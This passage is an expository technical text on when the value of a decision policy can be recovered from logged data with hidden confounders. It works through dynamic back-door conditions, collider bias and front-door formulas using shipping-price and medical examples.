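The proviso about rewards is needed for the factorisation. If n_t included a revenue figure that was not in s_t, that figure would be another leftover, and memorylessness would not justify dropping it. In the variant with hidden demand, the first week's revenue would need to be dropped but can't be.

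No intervention follows the last decision, so unconfoundedness and consistency give F_T(r_{T+1} | a_T, s_T) = P(r_{T+1} | a_T, s_T), the familiar result for a single decision within each value of the state. Multiplying the factors gives the theorem. The argument requires only dynamic unconfoundedness, which is the condition on the split graph from the alcohol example. When states are nested, the dynamic back-door condition implies dynamic unconfoundedness. The back-door condition is slightly stronger, but an analyst can check it on the original graph without splitting the graph.

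### Why the check must cover all later weeks

Readers who know MDPs may wonder why the third condition compares a decision in week 1 with revenue in week 50. If the state summarises the past, it might seem sufficient to check each decision against the *next* new variables:

for every t, S_t blocks every back-door path from A_t to N_{t+1}.

Andersen and Zhao give a two-decision example in which this same-period check passes but recovery is impossible. A hidden cause joins the first decision to the final reward, A_1 ↔ R_3, and the second state S_2 contains A_1. The check passes at the second decision because A_1 is not a collider on the path A_2 ← A_1 ↔ R_3, so having A_1 in the state blocks that path. It also passes at the first decision, where it doesn't cover rewards as late as R_3. Memorylessness holds too, but it doesn't constrain A_1 because it restricts only past variables that are missing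 from the state.

For example, suppose that in half of all cases a large customer privately tells staff about an order for the second departure. Staff charge a high first price 90% of the time when they hear of an order and 10% of the time when they don't. The second departure gets 80 bookings if the order is coming and 40 if it isn't. The graph allows the first price to affect these bookings, but here it has no effect. In the logs, the second departure averages 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 bookings after a high first price. The product formula would therefore predict 76 bookings for a policy of always starting high, but the policy would average 60, because charging a high price doesn't make the customer place an order.

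The full condition detects the problem because it compares A_1 with R_3 directly. The path A_1 ↔ R_3 starts with an arrowhead into A_1, and no state can block it because it has no intermediate variable.

Andersen and Zhao prove that the shorter, same-period check is equivalent to the full dynamic back-door condition when no state contains a past decision and the states are nested and memoryless. In the example, removing A_1 from S_2 would make A_1 a leftover. Memorylessness would then require A_1 to be separate from R_3, but the hidden cause would visibly violate that requirement.

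The proof extends the check one period at a time. If there were an open back-door path from A_k to some new variable several weeks later, we could compare the state at A_k with the state just before that variable.

- If the path avoids every variable on which the two states differ, it is also open given the later state, so the dropped decision A_k is linked to the new variable. This contradicts memorylessness.
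- If the path runs through a variable that entered the state in the meantime, then part of it is an open back-door path from A_k to an earlier new variable. The previous round of the argument has already excluded that.
- Otherwise the path runs through a variable that the state has since dropped, and this variable is linked to the new one, which again contradicts memorylessness.

Leaving past decisions out of the state may be reasonable in games and simulators, where the state is often a physical position. It isn't possible in the pricing example, because a state without A_{t-1} leaves the path A_{t-1} → A_t → B_{t+1} open and fails memorylessness. The pricing analyst therefore has to make the full check, which was easy above only because every path from past to future runs through the price itself.

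### A state that fails and still gives the right answer

The three conditions are sufficient for recovery, but they are not necessary. The basic pricing graph already shows this.

A policy that ignores history charges price a in week t with probability g_t(a). The natural choice of state is the empty one, S_t = ∅. It is nested, and there are no back-door paths to block, but memorylessness fails because last week's price is now a leftover and the path A_{t-1} → A_t → B_{t+1} is open.

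The obvious formula is correct all the same. Bookings have only one cause in the graph, the current price, and nothing confounds the two. Setting the price to a therefore produces the same distribution of bookings as observing it at a, namely P(b | a_t = a), and the expected revenue for the week is

Σ_a g_t(a) × a × E[B_{t+1} | A_t = a].

The failure comes from how staff set prices, not from the market. In the logs, last week's price helps predict this week's bookings because staff partly based this week's price on it. A policy that ignores history removes this dependence. Last week's price adds nothing to the prediction once this week's price is known, but memorylessness is defined without conditioning on the current decision.

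A rule that looks only at last week's bookings is in the same position. This table compares four states in the basic graph:

| State S_t | Memorylessness | Product formula gives the right value |
|---|---|---|
| {A_{t-1}} | holds | yes |
| {A_{t-1}, B_t} | holds | yes |
| {B_t} | fails | yes |
| empty | fails | yes |

An analyst who relied strictly on the criterion could still show that the value of a policy that ignores history is recoverable, by applying the theorem with the state {A_{t-1}}. Such a policy is a special case of one that may use A_{t-1}. However, the larger state can require more of the data. If staff never moved directly from the lowest price to the highest, positivity fails for that pair, and the formula with {A_{t-1}} has an undefined term wherever the policy would make that move. The formula with the empty state avoids this problem because it uses data from all the weeks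 in which staff charged the highest price.

An exact test exists for cases where the criterion is too strict. Bareinboim and colleagues quote a result by Tian and by Correa and Bareinboim that reduces the question about a policy to one about fixed decisions. The test uses the graph as it would be under the policy and keeps only the variables that have a directed path to the reward. The reward's distribution under the policy is recoverable if and only if the joint distribution of the reward and the other retained covariates is recoverable for each fixed setting of the retained decisions. For the policy that ignores history, the retained variables are A_t, B_{t+1} and R_{t+1}. The logs must therefore determine the joint distribution of bookings and revenue at each fixed price, and in this graph they do. The test establishes only whether a formula exists. The three conditions cover fewer cases,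 but they show which variables belong in the state and give a formula that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use.

### The assumption inside a standard MDP

Work on MDPs usually starts from a factorisation of the logs rather than a causal graph:

P(s_1) × Π_t P(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | a_t, s_t).

Evaluating a new policy means replacing P(a_t | s_t) with g_t(a_t | s_t) and leaving the other factors alone. The factorisation describes only the logs, so this replacement needs a causal justification. Andersen and Zhao justify it with an assumption they call *randomised decisions*, under which no decision has a hidden common cause with any other variable and the state S_t contains every direct cause of A_t. Every back-door path from a decision then begins with an arrow from a variable in the state. Conditioning on the state blocks the path at that variable, so the dynamic back-door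 condition holds.

Unconfoundedness holds almost automatically in a simulator, because the program that chooses the logged actions receives only the state. The same is true of an online service that randomises on purpose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies content recommendation systems in which the designer writes the logging policy and the software draws each recommendation from it, so unconfoundedness holds by construction.

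The pricing example shows that the assumption is stronger than necessary. Staff set A_t partly from B_t, so the state {A_{t-1}} omits a direct cause of the decision, and the decisions are not randomised given that state. The state still passes because B_t affects later revenue only through the price. A similar assumption used by Bareinboim and colleagues, "no unmeasured confounder", would also rule out this state, because it requires the recorded causes of each decision to be among the states and past decisions.

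Authors also differ in how openly they state the assumption. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls sequential ignorability of the logging policy the "canonical assumption" in learning from fixed batches of data. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) explains that the assumption so often goes unmentioned because, in the usual MDP setting, the learner performs the actions itself, so its data come from an experiment and the model does not need to represent confounding. Problems arise when a researcher applies the same model to records of somebody else's decisions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasises that the learner then has no control over how those decisions arose.

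The assumption is a strong one when people make the decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that, in medicine, the data must capture all the information that clinicians use to make treatment decisions. As in the alcohol example, unrecorded information causes a problem only if it also predicts the outcome, but good clinicians look for information that does. Andersen and Zhao mention a physician who considers a patient's concerns, which are never recorded in the database, and shipping staff who set prices after talking with a sales contact. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) adds that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible.

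Reweighting the records does not fix this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), citing work by Kallus and Zhou, explains that the usual weights rely on the probability of each decision given the recorded state, while the true probability also depends on the hidden factor. If staff charge a high price in 90% of strong weeks and 10% of weak ones, and the two are equally common, half of the logged prices are high. Weights based on that 50% treat strong and weak weeks alike, so the high-price records still come mostly from strong weeks.

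Drawing an MDP with one node for each state, action and reward can also show confounding where there is none. Suppose that a manager's mood affects the price A_t and nothing else. If S_t = {A_{t-1}}, then the next state, S_{t+1}, is the price A_t. A diagram with separate nodes for the price and the next state needs arrows from the mood to both, which makes the mood look like a hidden common cause that can't be adjusted for. Andersen and Zhao call this "phantom confounding". They recommend drawing the graph with the original variables, here prices and bookings, before choosing the state.

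## Past prices and vessel capacity: states with too little or too much in them

In the basic pricing example, an analyst could leave last week's price out of the state and still get the right value, because customers responded only to the current price. Andersen and Zhao vary the example by letting customers remember last week's price, so A_{t-1} now has an arrow to this week's bookings B_{t+1}. They also suppose that staff ignore earlier prices and bookings, so no arrow runs into any price.

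### When customers remember last week's price

Let the price be 1 or 2, in thousands of dollars, and let staff pick one at random each week with equal probability. Expected bookings are 5, minus 1 if this week's price is 2, and minus another 2 if last week's price was 2. The four combinations are equally common in the logs:

| Last week's price | This week's price | Expected bookings | Expected revenue |
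|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With an empty state, the formula uses only the average revenue at each price, which is (8 + 4)/2 = 6 at price 2 and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 at price 1. It therefore values "always 2" at 6 a week and "always 1" at 4. But after the first week, a company that always charges 2 stays in the last row of the table and earns 4 a week, while one that always charges 1 stays in the first row and earns 5. Both estimates are wrong, and they rank the policies in the wrong order.

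The figure of 6 is correctly what the company would earn from one week at the high price if a coin toss had decided the price the week before. Half the time, that week would benefit from goodwill left by a low price, but a company that charges 2 every week never creates any goodwill.

The empty state is nested and there are no back-door paths to block, but the edge A_{t-1} → B_{t+1} violates memorylessness. Memorylessness also failed in the basic graph, but this was harmless because the dependence came from how staff set prices. Here the dependence comes from the customers, so it persists under any new policy.

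The state {A_{t-1}} passes all three conditions, as it did in the basic graph, and the formula now gives the right long-run values:

| Policy | Weekly value with the empty state | Weekly value with {A_{t-1}} |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Always 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Alternate between 1 and 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Toss a coin, as in the logs | 5 | 5 |

As the last row shows, the empty-state formula predicts revenue under the logging policy perfectly, so this common check would not expose the formula's error. Comparing weeks with the same price but different past prices is more informative. At price 2, bookings average 4 after a low price and 2 after a high one, which shows that something is missing from the state.

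Alternating is the best policy in this example, but finding it also requires considering revenue beyond the current week. The high price brings in more that week whether the previous price was low (8 against 5) or high (4 against 3), so a company that considered only the current week would always charge the high price. Charging the low price after a high one lowers revenue by 1 that week but lets the company earn 8 instead of 4 the next week.

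Policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can account for such delayed gains if the state records them. With the empty state, it would settle on "always 2" and earn 4 a week, less than the 5 that staff earned by tossing coins. In simulations of their pricing examples, Andersen and Zhao also found that a policy learned from an unsuitable state can do worse than the one that produced the logs.

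### How long a memory the state needs

*Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017) uses the term *memoryless demand* for models in which demand depends only on the current price. Under such a model, the recommended price is always constant, and a seller who relies on it cannot learn how past prices affect today's sales. In that line of research, a high past price usually makes today's price look like a bargain, which is the opposite of the effect in the example above. An empty state would then undervalue a steadily high price instead of overvaluing it, but the analyst would still need past prices in the state.

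The advantage of alternating also depends on the setting. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024) describes a setting in which customers' memory of past prices fades exponentially, customers react more strongly to price rises than to cuts, and demand is otherwise linear in price. The total loss from using the best fixed price then stays below a constant, however long the company sells, whereas in the example above it grows by 0.5 every week.

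Sometimes the state must contain more than the quantity customers react to. In the model of *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025), customers compare an offer with a reference price, the lowest of the last several prices. Suppose they remember two prices. A customer who saw 1 and then 2 has the same reference price as one who saw 2 and then 1. But after another week at 2, the first customer's reference price rises to 2, while the second's stays at 1. The state therefore has to contain every remembered price, not just the lowest.

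The empty state gives the wrong answer even though the logs in the example come from a perfectly randomised experiment. Experimenters call the effect of past treatments on current outcomes *carryover*. It is a particular problem in *switchback* experiments, which turn a treatment on and off for a whole market. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) describe a ride-sharing platform that compares a rule that always sends the nearest driver with one that keeps drivers available where the platform will need them. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver rule benefits because the other rule has left drivers in good positions, much as a high price benefits from last week's low one.

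Hu and Wager define the effect of interest as the difference between always treating and never treating. In the pricing example, the difference between "always 2" and "always 1" is 4 − 5 = −1, while the simple comparison of high-price and low-price weeks gives 6 − 4 = +2. To correct this, they discard a *burn-in* period after each switch. If the pricing analyst discards every week in which the price has just changed, the remaining weeks correctly average 5 at the low price and 4 at the high one, but the discarded weeks are the ones needed to evaluate alternation.

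In Hu and Wager's model, carryover fades but never fully disappears. They show that the error of a standard switchback experiment shrinks no faster than T^{-1/3}, where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes at least eight times as much data. With suitable burn-in periods, it takes little more than four times as much. If carryover stops after m periods, the last m treatments are enough to account for it, and *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a test of whether a proposed m is long enough.

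### When capacity is in the state

Since leaving out a variable caused the trouble, it may seem safest to include everything on file before the decision. Andersen and Zhao's capacity example rules this out. The company records the vessel's capacity C_t before it sets the price A_t. Port congestion, which the data omit, reduces the supply of containers and raises costs, so it affects both capacity and price. A market trend, also missing from the data, affects both the capacity the company provides and the bookings it receives. The relevant path is

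A_t ↔ C_t ↔ B_{t+1}.

Capacity is a collider on this path, so including C_t in the state opens it.

A version with two coins shows how large the error can be. Let U (congestion) and W (the market) be independent fair coins. Staff set A = U, with 1 for the high price, and the ship fills up (B = 1) when W = 1. Capacity is normal (C = 1) when U = W and reduced (C = 0) otherwise. The reward is B. The logs contain four equally common kinds of week:

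| U | W | Price A | Capacity C | Ship full B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Price has no effect on bookings here, so every pricing rule fills half the ships. Now consider the rule "A = C", which charges the high price when capacity is normal and the low price when it is reduced. Staff happened to comply with this rule in the second and fourth rows, and the ship was full both times. With C in the state, the formula gives

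P(C = 0) P(B = 1 | A = 0, C = 0) + P(C = 1) P(B = 1 | A = 1, C = 1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The true value is 0.5. The logged price matched capacity in exactly the weeks when the market was strong, but setting the price to match capacity does not strengthen the market.

For a fixed price, the formula gives the correct 0.5, but only because symmetry makes the errors at the two levels of capacity cancel. If capacity were normal only when both coins showed 1, adjusting for it would give "always 1" a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, although the true value would still be 0.5.

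The state {A_{t-1}, C_t} passes memorylessness, because the company tosses new coins each week and earlier weeks carry no information about later ones. It fails the dynamic back-door condition. The smaller state {A_{t-1}} passes both. (In a richer graph where staff also react to last week's bookings, the larger state would fail memorylessness as well, through the path C_{t-1} ↔ B_t → A_t → B_{t+1}.)

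### Good predictions and valid ones

A variable that perfectly predicts what happens next in the logs can still make predictions about another policy much worse. In the logs, price and capacity together determine exactly whether the ship fills, while price alone doesn't help predict it. A procedure that selected variables for forecasting accuracy would therefore always include capacity in the state.

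Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give a medical example of the same gap. One published diabetes model uses a single blood-sugar measure, HbA1c, as its state. Kidney function affects patients' later health, and clinical guidelines vary treatment according to it, so it may confound the data. Analysts can test whether adding earlier records to the current state improves predictions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that if it does not, then under certain regularity conditions any hidden cause of treatment depends on the past only through the state. Hidden causes that arise afresh in each period, like the two coins, can remain, and they bias the transition probabilities estimated from the logs. Bruns-Smith and Zhou therefore assume a limit on how strongly hidden causes affect treatment and compute the worst value consistent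 with that limit.

### Whether any formula could score the rule

When one formula fails, another might still work. The exact test from the basic pricing example, which draws on Tian's *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012), can determine whether any does. For "A = C", the analyst needs the joint distribution of capacity and bookings at each fixed price. A second model of the same market shows that the logs do not determine this distribution.

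In this model, staff again set the price by the coin U, but capacity is C = W. The market now determines which price customers prefer, and the ship fills exactly when A = W. The model uses only edges that the graph permits, including the arrow from price to bookings. In both models, the four combinations in the table are equally common and no others occur, so the logs are the same. But only in the second model does "A = C" fill every ship.

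So the value of "A = C" could be 0.5 or 1, and no formula can determine which from the logs. The problem remains even when the logs have no gaps. Suppose that in 10% of weeks, chosen at random, capacity in the first model and bookings in the second take the opposite value. Every combination then has positive probability, but the two models still produce identical logs, and the value of "A = C" is 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other.

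The company can still recover the value of a policy that ignores capacity by using the state {A_{t-1}}. Adding C_t to the state would let the company consider more policies, but it cannot use the logs to recover the value of those that depend on C_t.

### How worried to be about colliders

Epidemiologists call this structure *M-bias*, because the graph looks like an M when the two hidden causes are drawn at the top. They disagree about how much it matters. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, show that in linear models M-bias tends to be small compared with ordinary confounding, and they generally favour adjusting for a covariate when in doubt.

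A calculation makes their result plausible. Suppose all variables have variance 1 and each hidden cause influences both of its effects with strength 0.5. Price and capacity then have a correlation of 0.25, as do capacity and bookings. If price has no effect on bookings, adjusting for capacity produces a spurious effect of −0.25²/(1 − 0.25²), or about −0.07. A single hidden cause of price and bookings, with the same strengths, would produce a spurious effect of 0.25. The collider bias is smaller because it depends on the product of four strengths of 0.5 instead of two.

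The coin example is much worse because its links are deterministic and the rule exploits the interaction that the collider creates. Real markets probably fall somewhere in between. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes the practical importance of such bias as still debated.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) suggests adjusting only for earlier variables that are direct or indirect causes of the treatment or the outcome. This rule excludes capacity in the example above, but it is less helpful if staff also look at capacity when they set prices. The path A_t ← C_t ↔ B_{t+1} is then open if the state omits capacity, and A_t ↔ C_t ↔ B_{t+1} is open if the state includes it, so neither state meets the criterion. Ding and Miratrix also study this mixed case and find that ordinary confounding usually grows faster than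 M-bias as a graph departs from the pure M shape.

An analyst can also condition on a collider just by restricting the sample. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) discusses a study of preterm delivery that includes only non-diabetic mothers. A mother's unrecorded socioeconomic status may affect both her risk of diabetes and her risk of preterm delivery, so this restriction can open a path. In the coin example, an analyst who kept only weeks of normal capacity would find that every high-price ship was full and every low-price ship was not.

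### Drawing a whole state as one node

A valid state can also look invalid because of how the graph is drawn, as with the manager's mood in the basic pricing example. Andersen and Zhao illustrate this phantom confounding with a process that has a recorded covariate L_t, a decision A_t and a reward R_{t+1}. A hidden variable U_t affects A_t but has no arrow to later covariates or rewards. Each decision also affects the next (A_t → A_{t+1}).

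Because of that last arrow, the state {L_t} fails memorylessness. Adding the previous decision fixes this, and S_t = {A_{t-1}, L_t} satisfies all three conditions. The next state is then S_{t+1} = {A_t, L_{t+1}}. Since U_t causes A_t, and A_t belongs to S_{t+1}, a diagram with a single node for each state contains the path

A_t ← U_t → S_{t+1},

which looks like a back-door path that no recorded variable can block. Among the original variables, there is no such path. The arrow U_t → S_{t+1} is just the arrow U_t → A_t drawn a second time, because A_t appears in the diagram both as a decision and as part of the next state.

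The dynamic back-door condition avoids this double counting because it compares A_t only with *new* variables, those that arrive after the decision, which here are L_{t+1} and R_{t+1}. The merged diagram doesn't distinguish new variables from old ones, so it would look the same if U_t did affect L_{t+1} and the confounding were real. An analyst with only the merged diagram, and not the graph of the original variables that Andersen and Zhao recommend, might abandon usable logs or look for data on a harmless hidden cause.

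Merging variables can mislead even when no variable appears twice. Suppose port congestion affects the price and the length of the queue at the port, while the price affects customer enquiries, which affect bookings. The queue has no effect on bookings. Comparing bookings at different prices recovers the effect of price on bookings, because no open back-door path connects them. If the queue and enquiries are merged into one node called "conditions", congestion appears to be a hidden common cause of price and conditions, and conditions appear to transmit the whole effect of price on bookings, so that effect is no longer recoverable in the merged graph.

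Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, show that if merging creates no directed cycle, any effect recoverable in the merged graph is also recoverable in the original. An effect that is not recoverable in the merged graph may still be recoverable in the original. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026) repeats this warning for analysts who work only from the merged graph.

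Nykänen and colleagues also give conditions under which both verdicts carry over for effects that don't involve the merged variables. One sufficient condition has two parts. First, every outside cause of the group must have a directed path through the group's members to every outside effect of the group. Second, no hidden cause may affect both a member and a variable outside the group. The "conditions" node fails the first part because congestion affects the queue but has no path through it to bookings. It fails the second because congestion also affects the price.

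## Two linked decisions: one policy recoverable, another not

In the capacity example, the company could recover the value of rules that ignore capacity but not of rules that depend on it. Whether a policy's value can be recovered can also depend on which decisions the policy takes over. Andersen and Zhao show this with a graph in which a hidden cause links two decisions, A_1 ↔ A_2, and the later decision affects the final reward, A_2 → R_3.

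Suppose the shipping company sets an opening price A_1 for each departure and an updated price A_2 a week later. Staff have a private sales target that influences both prices. Customers know nothing about the target, so it affects revenue only through the prices. The logs look like this, with revenue in thousands of dollars:

| Opening price | Updated price | Share of departures | Average revenue |
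|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 40% | 40 |
| Low | High | 10% | 70 |
| High | Low | 10% | 30 |
| High | High | 40% | 60 |

The value of some policies can be computed directly from these logs. If the company opens with the low price and then charges the high one, it earns 70 per departure. If it leaves the opening price to staff and always charges the high updated price, it earns the average of 70 and 60, which is 65. Neither figure depends on why the two prices usually match.

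Now suppose the company sets only the opening price and lets staff choose the updated price as before. Perhaps staff pick the opening price at random and then stick with it 80% of the time. Or perhaps the target determines the opening price, and the updated price follows the target 80% of the time, whatever the opening price was. Both accounts produce exactly the logs above, but they give different values:

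| Policy | Value if staff stick with the opening price | Value if staff follow the target |
|---|---|---|
| Open high, leave the update to staff | 54 | 45 |
| Open low, leave the update to staff | 46 | 55 |

The logs can't even show which opening price is better.

Matching how often staff choose each price differs from leaving the choice to them. Suppose the company opens high and then draws the updated price at random, with an 80% chance of the high one. This policy reproduces the frequencies in the logs, but the updated price now depends on a random draw instead of the target. The policy is worth 54 under both accounts.

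### Checking a decision after replacing the later ones

The dynamic back-door condition fails in this graph because of the path A_1 ↔ A_2 → R_3. Only A_2 could block this path, and it occurs too late to be included in the state S_1. So no choice of state satisfies the condition, even for the policies whose value we just obtained from the table.

Dynamic unconfoundedness, Andersen and Zhao's weaker condition from the alcohol example, makes the same check after the policy's rules have replaced the later decisions. If the policy sets both prices, the updated price splits into the one that staff would have chosen and the one that the policy sets. The hidden target points only to the price that staff would have chosen, which affects nothing. The path from A_1 to revenue therefore comes to a dead end. For the updated price, the path A_2 ↔ A_1 → R_3 remains, but the state S_2 = {A_1} blocks it.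 The value is then

Σ_{a_1, a_2} g_1(a_1) g_2(a_2 | a_1) E[R_3 | a_1, a_2].

If the policy sets only the updated price, only the check on A_2 matters, and the logged P(a_1) replaces g_1(a_1). If it sets only the opening price, the updated price still follows the target, and the path A_1 ↔ A_2 → R_3 stays open.

Including A_1 in the state can introduce bias. Suppose an early market forecast L_1 affects both the opening price A_1 and revenue R_3. A_1 is a collider on the path A_2 ↔ A_1 ← L_1 → R_3, so conditioning on A_1 opens the path. The analyst must also keep L_1 in S_2 to block that path.

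Andersen and Zhao compare their argument with the principle of optimality of Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming. Under this principle, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for whatever situation the first decision led to, so one can solve such a problem by starting with the last decision. Identification proceeds in the same order. The analyst first works out what the policy's last rule would achieve in each situation, then takes that rule as given and checks whether the decision before it is confounded. A company that hands the last decision back to staff can't take this first step, because the staff's rule still depends on the hidden target.

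### When the opening price works only through early bookings

Andersen and Zhao conclude that the reward's distribution is generally impossible to identify when the policy sets only A_1. The two accounts of the staff's behaviour prove this conclusion if the graph has an arrow A_1 → A_2, but it can be wrong without that arrow.

In the simplest case, staff ignore both the opening price and everything it affects when they update. This rules out the account in which they stick with the opening price. A_2 is then not an effect of A_1, so ordinary back-door adjustment for A_2 is valid. The adjusted mean, Σ_{a_2} P(a_2) E[R_3 | a_1, a_2], is 45 for a high opening price and 55 for a low one. A_2 could have served as a state variable if it had come earlier.

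A more realistic possibility is that staff look at early bookings L_2, so that the opening price reaches the updated price only along A_1 → L_2 → A_2. Suppose that early bookings are strong after 80% of low opening prices and 20% of high ones. To keep the arithmetic short, let revenue now be 70 after a high updated price and 40 after a low one, regardless of anything else. Half of all departures open high, exactly those with a demanding target. Staff then update as follows:

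| Logged opening price | Early bookings | Chance of a high updated price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 10% |
| Low | Strong | 50% |
| High | Weak | 50% |
| High | Strong | 90% |

In the logs, departures that opened high average 57.4 and those that opened low average 52.6. An analyst who compared these averages would recommend opening high. The correct formula is

P(R_3(a_1) = r) = Σ_{l_2, a_2} P(l_2 | a_1) P(r | a_1, l_2, a_2) Σ_{a'} P(a') P(a_2 | a', l_2).

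The outer factors describe how early bookings respond to the opening price and how revenue arises, and nothing confounds either. The inner sum describes how staff respond to early bookings. It adjusts for the logged opening price to block the back-door path L_2 ← A_1 ↔ A_2. The opening price therefore has two roles in the formula. The policy sets a_1, while a' runs over the logged prices, which carry information about the target.

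The inner sum gives a high updated price 70% of the time after strong early bookings (the average of 50% and 90%) and 30% of the time after weak ones. A high opening price thus leads to a high updated price with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, and a low one with probability 0.62. The values are 51.4 for opening high and 58.6 for opening low, so the raw averages rank the two policies in the wrong order.

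This is a variant of Pearl's *front-door* formula. Bareinboim and colleagues give the standard version, in which an action and the reward share a hidden cause, but the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate variable. Similar formulas exist for MDPs.

An arrow A_1 → A_2 would invalidate the inner sum, because a' would then directly influence the updated price as well as carry information about the target. The formula would average over an input that the policy holds fixed. A hidden cause of both early bookings and the updated price would also make recovery impossible. The same formula would still apply if a hidden cause, such as market demand, affected early bookings and final revenue.

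### A failed criterion and an impossible recovery

When no state passes, Andersen and Zhao's theorem is inconclusive. Proving that no formula exists requires two models that imply the same distribution of logged data but different values for the policy, as in the capacity example, or an algorithm that establishes that such a pair exists.

The distinction also changes the conclusion about their other two-decision graph, where the edge A_1 ↔ R_3 showed why a same-period check is too weak. They write that this edge rules out identification of any policy with any choice of state, but that claim is too strong. A policy that sets only A_2 is recoverable, because A_1 and L_2 are recorded and block every back-door path from A_2. If a policy sets A_1, its value is unrecoverable when A_1 may affect R_3 directly, but another front-door formula recovers it when A_1 affects R_3 only through L_2 and A_2.

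In the earlier example of that graph, a large customer's private order made a high first price look better than it was. If the company knows that the first price can't affect bookings for the second departure, it can average over the logged first prices. Half of those prices were high and half were low. Bookings were 76 after the high ones and 44 after the low ones, so the average is 60, which is correct.

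The following table assumes that the graph contains no hidden causes besides the one named and that L_2 is on record.

| Hidden link | How A_1 acts | Policy sets only A_1 | Policy sets only A_2 | Policy sets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_1 ↔ A_2 | Directly on A_2 | Not recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| A_1 ↔ A_2 | On A_2 only through L_2 | Recoverable, though no state passes | Recoverable | Recoverable |
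| A_1 ↔ R_3 | Directly on R_3 | Not recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A_1 ↔ R_3 | On R_3 only through L_2 and A_2 | Recoverable, though no state passes | Recoverable | Recoverable, though no state passes |

### From fixed plans to plans that react

The idea of checking each decision after replacing the later ones predates Andersen and Zhao's work. It appears in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013; first presented in 1995), which deals with plans that fix every decision in advance.

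The example concerns AIDS patients and bactrim, a drug that prevents a common infection called PCP. Doctors choose the first dose, A_1, partly based on the patient's history of PCP, which nobody recorded. They choose the second dose, A_2, after seeing whether PCP has occurred since the first (L_2). The unrecorded history also affects L_2. PCP does not directly affect survival, Y, because doctors can treat it, but it is a sign of the patient's hidden immune status, which does.

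For each decision A_k, the analyst looks for a set Z_k of recorded variables that A_k doesn't affect. The test removes the arrows out of A_k and the arrows into all later decisions. In what remains, the earlier decisions and the sets Z_1, ..., Z_k must separate A_k from Y. For bactrim, Z_1 can be empty and Z_2 = {L_2}, which gives

P(Y(a_1, a_2) = y) = Σ_{l_2} P(y | a_1, l_2, a_2) P(l_2 | a_1).

In the pricing example, removing the arrows into later decisions also deletes A_1 ↔ A_2, so any plan that fixes both prices in advance already passes this 1995 test.

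An unnecessary variable in Z_1 can make it impossible to find a valid Z_2, even though a different Z_1 would have allowed one. Pearl and Robins prove that the analyst avoids this problem by choosing any minimal Z_k at each step, meaning a valid set from which nothing can be left out.

If the second dose depends on PCP, the policy restores the arrow L_2 → A_2 that the fixed plan removed, which reopens the path A_1 ← history → L_2 → A_2 → Y. In the pricing example, by contrast, letting the policy set a later decision closed a path.

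Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival depends only on the second dose and is 90% with it and 60% without it. Half of all patients received the first dose, and PCP developed in half of those who received it and half of those who did not. Two accounts would produce these same logs. In the first, doctors chose patients at random and the drug does nothing against PCP. In the second, doctors gave it to exactly the high-risk half, whose risk it cut from 90% to 50%, and it would have cut everyone else's from 50% to 10%. If everyone receives the first dose, 50% will develop PCP on the first account but only 30% on the second. Giving the second dose only to those who develop PCP would then lead to 75% survival on the first account and 69% on the second. The fixed plan of giving everyone both doses leads to 90% survival on either account.

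*Identifying Optimal Sequential Decisions* (Dawid and Didelez, 2012; first presented in 2008) extends the test to adaptive policies. The extended test removes only those arrows into later decisions that the new policy doesn't use. The underlying condition is that, among patients with the same recorded history and current treatment, outcomes must have the same distribution whether the logging policy or the new policy chose that treatment, provided that the new policy makes all later choices.

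This test requires a separate graph for each decision. Dawid and Didelez show that passing it implies stability, the assumption they used to justify the g-formula, if every rule may use all earlier observations, every covariate can influence the outcome under the strategy, and a mild technical assumption holds. Stability is simpler to check because it can be checked with one graph.

This collapse happens because a rule that may react to any covariate can pass confounding in that covariate on to the outcome, so the analyst can no longer ignore the effect of early decisions on intermediate observations. The linked prices satisfy stability, because revenue at given prices has the same distribution whoever set them. The bactrim example violates it, since the rate of PCP after the first dose may be 50% in the logs and 30% under the policy. A search for the best strategy normally includes rules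 that use everything on record, so it usually needs stability, the stronger property, even when the logs suffice to compare fixed plans.

### Tian's reduction and an effect that nobody needs

None of these tests is necessary for recovery. The exact test, already used for the pricing examples, keeps only the variables that can influence the reward under the policy. It comes from a paper by Tian that first appeared in 2008. Tian proved that passing the test is sufficient for recovery and conjectured that it is also necessary. In 2010, Dawid and Didelez described the general question as apparently open, though they pointed to Tian's paper. Bareinboim and colleagues now state that passing the test is both sufficient and necessary.

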